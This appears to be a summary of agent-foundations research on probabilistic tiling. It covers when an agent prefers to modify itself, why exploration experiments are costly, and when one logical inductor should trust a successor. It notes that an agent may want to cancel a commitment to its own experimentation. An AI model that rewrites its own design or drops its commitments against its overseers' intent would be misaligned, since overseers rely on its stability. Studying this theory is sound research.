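These conditions weaken the old assumption and also add some of the accuracy that Faith in Joint Argmax left out, but only for repeated choices whose results the agent sees. A careless calculator that opened boxes every day, for example, would see itself win 60 times in 100 and would have to lower its estimate.

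The average error can also go to zero while individual errors keep recurring. Suppose the error is $10 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero on all the others. The first 10,000 rounds include 100 with an error, so the average error is 10 cents, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. Yet there is always another round on which the agent may strictly prefer to modify itself. Such rare errors hardly matter for ordinary losses, but a single one can be enough for the agent to modify itself permanently.

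The agent's choices must also suit each other, even if its errors in value are small. The text first assumes that one act is best whatever the other response is, and that the agent regards its two responses as independent. The first condition isn't enough by itself. For example, one act might be worth 0.9 if the other response is good and 0.2 if it is bad, while a second act is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first act is better in both cases. But if the agent believes that choosing the first act goes with the bad response and choosing the second goes with the good one, it values the acts at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the second.

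The text offers two ways to do without independence. One is to consider only situations in which the agent's actual act is best whatever the other response is. The agent can check this condition itself but may miss the best overall policy. This approach also excludes the two-button problem, where the right press depends on the other press.

The other way is to experiment. The agent commits to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, but more and more rarely. In a repeated two-button game, it might try the four pairs in turn on the square-numbered rounds. By round 10,000 it has tried each pair 25 times and knows that "green, green" pays $10. The experiments earn $3.75 on average instead of $10, but they take up only one in a hundred of those rounds, so they cost about 6 cents a round overall.

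*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* found that experiments break its own argument, because an agent prefers a successor that skips them. Here the loss from experiments disappears in the average, but on any square-numbered round the agent would still expect to earn more by pressing green twice. The text relies on the agent keeping an agreement with itself. Its theorem covers only modifications that fix a single response, so it doesn't rule out the agent wanting to cancel the agreement. An agent that chooses only once can't use this method.

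The text's agent also has an easier task than UDT 1.0 because, in the repeated setting, it picks the best pair of responses from a single table of estimated values. For two choices, this is close to choosing a whole policy, as UDT 1.1 does. The agent also compares "keep my design" with "modify it" using the same day's probabilities, so the comparison doesn't rely on conclusions its later self has yet to reach.

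The author lists as an open problem the case where a successor runs its own inductor and therefore has its own probabilities. Demski has since taken up a version of this problem. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he wants to model human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, and to ask when the first should trust the second.
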